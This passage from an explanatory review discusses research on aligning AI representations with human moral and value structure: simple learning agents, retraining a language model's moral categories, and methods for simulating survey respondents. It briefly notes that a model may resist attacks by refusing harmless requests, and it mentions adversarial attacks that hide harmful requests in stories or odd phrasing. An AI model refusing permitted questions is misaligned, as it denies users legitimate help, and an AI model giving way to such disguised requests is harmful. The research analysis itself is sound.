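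The published p-values, mostly below 0.0001, overstate the evidence. A correlation of 0.13 couldn't reach that level with 20 models, so the calculation must treat the 100 runs of each model as separate evidence. With 20 matrices, the standard error could be as large as 0.23. With an error that large, the results for morality, integrity and loyalty on new actions would still be significant, but most of the first-phase results would not.

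Four entries in the first phase also have the wrong sign. More human-like matrices led to slightly more choices below 50 for morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty. Wynn and colleagues found that the better-aligned agents took more actions just under the cutoff but far fewer with scores near zero. That behaviour is safer, and it shows how much a count of harmful choices depends on the cutoff.

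Difficulty is the exception. Wynn and colleagues suggest this is because people differ in which actions they find hard, so an average over 20 people doesn't reflect a shared view. They describe the effect on new actions (−0.24) as not significant, but it is about as large in size as the 0.23 for enjoyability, which they count in favour of alignment. Going by the table, alignment may have done some harm for difficulty.

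### What the text-length control rules out

A human similarity matrix might help with any learning task. To check this, the researchers built a matrix in which two actions are similar if their descriptions have similar lengths, and added a task in which the reward is the length of the description. The figures below are the number of choices, out of 1,000, that scored under 50.

| What the agent learned | First phase: human matrix | First phase: length matrix | New actions: human matrix | New actions: length matrix |
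|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 38 | 594 | 18 | 438 |
| Fairness | 15 | 530 | 3 | 430 |
| Compassion | 57 | 650 | 410 | 562 |
| Difficulty | 26 | 254 | 144 | 574 |
| Text length | 72 | 31 | 476 | 531 |

While learning, the agent made 38 immoral choices with the human matrix and 594 with the length matrix. Among actions it had never tried, it made 18 and 438, respectively. The length matrix was better only for learning text length, and only in the first phase. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to the matrix's sensitivity to how the actions are split into halves.

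A complete match with human similarities didn't guarantee good choices. On new actions, the agent with the human matrix made 410 choices that people rated as more cruel than compassionate. Some of these may have been unavoidable, since many of the 50 actions are refusals or demands.

The control shows only that an irrelevant structure does badly. It doesn't show whether the human matrix helps because it reflects how people think or because it contains moral information. People asked to compare stealing a quarter with refusing to pay a taxi may call them similar partly because both are wrong. If so, any matrix that encodes right and wrong would work, even if it otherwise bore little resemblance to human thinking. Repeating the experiment after removing differences in moral score from the human matrix would show how much of the benefit remains.

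In a further test, the researchers gradually blended the embedding models' matrices with the human one. Performance improved on every measure as the human share rose. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of 20 separate models, but the same doubt applies, because each step also adds more human judgements to the agent.

### From a simple agent to a chatbot

These agents are very different from a deployed model. They choose from a short list, receive a number after every choice, and can't change the similarities between actions that they work with, while a language model's representations change as it trains. Their values come from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and all 50 actions come from one category of one dataset.

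In a step towards realistic models, Wynn and colleagues had nine chat models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, play the game in text. Each model received the past actions and their rewards, then picked the next action. Alignment correlated at only 0.10 with the average reward and at −0.16 with the number of immoral choices. The models had almost no room to improve, because most averaged less than one immoral choice per run.

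A chat model can already label stealing as wrong before it gets any feedback, so this game can't test whether a better structure would help it learn. A harder version would use values that the model can't predict, such as one user's unusual preferences. Wynn and colleagues suggest something similar, using each person's own similarity judgements instead of an average.

### Retraining a model's moral categories

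Changing the structure inside a language model is harder than swapping one matrix for another. Li, Teng and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, tried it on one model in March. They started from prototype theory, which holds that people organise concepts around central cases. Just as a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, some acts are more typical betrayals than others.

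The theory suggests two structural tests. Opposed moral categories should be far apart in a model's activations, and within each category, typical cases should be closer to the centre than unusual ones. The researchers tested 23 models on about 251,000 moral descriptions built from Social-Chemistry-101, a collection of everyday social norms. The models often failed both tests, and neither greater size nor alignment training fixed this.

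They then changed Qwen3-8B using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They picked out the features for moral concepts and rearranged the relations between them to match the human data. The changed model won 75% of pairwise comparisons on Flames, an independent set of adversarial safety questions. An answer can win a comparison and still be unsafe, so the win rate doesn't measure how often the model's answers were safe.

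The larger test came in September. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, developed a training method called representational similarity optimisation. It adjusts a model's activations until they reflect how people categorise moral situations, without grading the model's replies. For comparison, they used the same 251,334 human annotations to train models in the standard way, on their replies.

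| | Training on replies | Training on structure |
|---|---|---|
| Moral categories inside the model | Largely unchanged | Reorganised |
| Explicit moral judgements | Learned as intended | More modest gains |
| Resistance to adversarial attacks | Worse | Better |

The last row matters most because it is the furthest from what either method trained. An adversarial attack might hide a harmful request in a story or an odd phrasing. The improvement from training on structure held across model sizes, benchmarks and kinds of attack.

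The method that produced better explicit judgements also produced models that were easier to attack. This is the best evidence so far that structure affects behaviour, because if one method had simply trained the models more thoroughly, it should have done better on both tests. The result also shows that per-item agreement can mislead, because someone who checked only the explicit judgements would have chosen the more vulnerable models.

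Other explanations remain possible. Training on moral judgements may weaken a model's earlier safety training, which would explain why the standard method made models more vulnerable, regardless of how it changed their categories. The improvement from the new method could come simply from pushing harmful and harmless content further apart, rather than from matching the finer human gradations. Training another copy of the model with the typicality ratings shuffled within each category would test this. A model can also resist attacks by refusing more requests of every kind, so robustness means little without the rate at which the model refuses harmless questions.

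The claim that current models lack this moral structure also depends on how researchers look for it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared directions for basic moral concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty, with sparse-autoencoder features in four models. It found interpretable features for these concerns, but the match peaked around layers 15 to 19 in two Llama models and in the final layers of Qwen3-30B. Two moral categories could therefore look alike in one layer and separate clearly in another. They could also look alike because all moral text shares a component, as can happen with Schwartz's values.

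The same paper found that instruction tuning changed which concerns stood out in Llama, from fairness and loyalty to care and sanctity. Li and colleagues found that the deficits persisted across stages of alignment. These findings are compatible because training may make one concern more prominent without better separating it from its opposite.

### Combining two models to simulate one respondent

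For simulated surveys, the aim is a population whose answers go together as people's do. Untrained simulators usually fail at this, and training on single questions doesn't help much because it never shows the model which answers came from the same person. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, divide the job between two models:

1. The first model learns from one question at a time, together with facts about the respondent. It estimates what share of a group gives each answer.
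2. The second learns from completed questionnaires, with the questions in random order. It sees a person's earlier answers before predicting the next one.
3. The second model writes 16 candidate questionnaires for each simulated respondent.
4. A program gives each candidate a weight, so that the weighted shares for every question match the first model's estimates. It then draws whole questionnaires according to these weights.

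The program finds the weights that change the second model's population as little as possible. It never edits an answer, so most of the links remain. Suppose the second model estimates 50% support for each of two policies, while the first model estimates 30%.

| | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the second model | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| After weighting | 21% | 9% | 9% | 61% |

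The correlation between the two opinions falls slightly, from 0.60 to 0.57, while the odds ratio, (both × neither) / (only A × only B), stays at exactly 16.

The method's total error also splits neatly in two. If T is the human population, Q the simulated one and Qₜ the population that the weighting would produce with perfectly accurate shares, then under ideal conditions

D(T‖Q) = D(T‖Qₜ) + D(Qₜ‖Q),

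where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term is the error in how answers go together, and the second comes from errors in the shares. In practice, 16 candidates per person may not include enough rare combinations for an exact match.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on the 21 value items in the European Social Survey, which follow Schwartz's theory, and on 12 questions about teachers' confidence in their work. One of their structural measures is Cronbach's alpha, which shows how consistently people answer r questions about the same thing:

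α = (r / (r − 1)) × (1 − sum of the variances of the answers / variance of their sum).

If the answers are unrelated, the two variances are equal and α is 0. For Qwen3.5-9B on the value items, the table shows the error in α, in the distribution of single answers, and in the distribution of combinations of answers about the same value. The last two errors are measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of Kullback–Leibler divergence. Lower is better for all three.

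| | New countries: α | New countries: single answers | New countries: combinations | New countries and values: α | New countries and values: single answers | New countries and values: combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survey training | 0.625 | 0.084 | 0.175 | 0.470 | 0.078 | 0.141 |
| Trained on single questions | 0.493 | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.378 | 0.038 | 0.061 |
| Trained on questions in sequence | 0.089 | 0.045 | 0.049 | 0.099 | 0.054 | 0.075 |
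| Two models combined | 0.028 | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.078 | 0.038 | 0.045 |

The middle rows show the trade-off of using a single model. Training on questions in sequence greatly improved α but made single answers less accurate in 11 of 12 settings (two surveys, two models and three kinds of test). The combined method had the best structural scores in all 12 settings and, after rounding to three decimals, matched or beat the others on single answers in 11. In the remaining setting, its error on single answers was 0.017, compared with 0.015 for the best other method. The combined method therefore improved structure with almost no loss of accuracy on single answers, but it required a second trained model and many more generated questionnaires.

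Matching the structure also seems to take less data than matching the shares. With only 1,000 training respondents instead of 28,268, the error in α on new values was 0.066, about the same as with the full data, while the error on single answers more than doubled, from 0.024 to 0.054. The comparison is rough because the two runs used different test samples.

When both the countries and the values were new, the error on combinations was five times as large as when only the countries were new. The links the second model learns are therefore partly specific to the values it trained on.

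A bigger limitation is that these scores compare only answers about the same value, which make up just 12 of the 210 possible pairs among the 21 items. A model could get a near-perfect α for each value and still get the relations between values wrong. For example, the scores don't test whether simulated people who care about tradition care less about stimulation, as Schwartz's circle predicts.

Huang and colleagues also tested the methods on a practical decision. They surveyed people about buying small treats, then used each method's simulated customers to choose a price and the amount to stock. The right choice depends on how each person's answers go together, because someone who buys often but only at low prices adds nothing to demand at a high price. They then calculated the profit each choice would make, using the answers of 97 people whose data the models had not been given.

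The combined method earned the most at both production costs tested, while the untrained model left about 880 unsold units per 1,000 potential customers. But the combined method's advantage over training in sequence, the next-best method, was small, and the confidence interval included zero. Its better structural score therefore didn't lead to a clearly better decision, though 97 people may be too few to detect a difference.

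### Building lasting differences into personas

The combined method needs completed questionnaires from real people, while Bang and colleagues' latent-predisposition personas (November 2026) need only published group-level results, such as the share of Democrats giving each answer. The personas change the prompt instead of training the model.

Bang and colleagues set the odds of each random trait in advance. Interest in politics is high for 25% of personas, middling for 35% and low for 40%, and each of six values is equally likely to be not very, somewhat or very important. Disagreement with the party depends on interest, as in Converse's account. Personas with high interest never depart from the party line, while those with middling interest hold their party's typical views on 48% of issues, and those with low interest on 19%.

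Two adjustments follow. The first, called sharpening, makes each persona more consistent by raising its answer probabilities to the power 1/τ and rescaling them to add up to one. With the chosen τ of 0.15, probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% become about 97%, 3% and 0.2%. The second adjustment shifts the answers so that each party's totals match the real ones, while mostly preserving the order of personas within the party.

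Sharpening makes all the ordinary personas in a party give the party's most common answer, while lasting individual differences let personas be consistent without being identical. When the researchers compared methods at the same level of consistency, their method had the smallest error in the correlation matrix for both open models on all three surveys. They had tuned it on half of one survey and changed only the names of the issues for the other two.

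The gain shrank when each rival method used its own best settings. The new personas were then significantly better in only one of the six combinations, and never significantly worse. On the survey used for tuning, Qwen's rival personas had errors similar to those of the new personas but were 1.6 to 2.9 times less consistent.

Per-item accuracy does not fall, but only because the second adjustment forces the totals to be right. Researchers have no totals to match when they ask a new question, which is when a simulated survey would be most useful. The comparison between methods is still fair because the others received the same adjustment. A program that drew each answer independently from the party totals, without a language model, had a larger error in every combination. Its links between unrelated issues were about half as strong as people's.

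The method still does not fully match human data. If the sampling noise of 1.10 between two human samples adds to the squared error, about 1.27 of Qwen's correlation error of 1.68 is real. The same calculation gives 1.95 to 2.29 for ordinary personas with sharpening, so the method removes roughly 35% to 45% of the real error. Links between unrelated issues are now about 1.10 times as strong as in people, compared with 1.06 times for a second human sample. Most of the remaining error must therefore be in which questions go together, or in the links within an issue.

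Bang and colleagues also tested the personas on a measure they weren't tuned on. In one of the surveys on federal spending, some respondents had seen the issue framed in a particular way before answering. A realistic simulated public should shift its answers by about as much as those people did. The new personas were only partly better at this, so more realistic links between opinions didn't ensure realistic reactions to framing.
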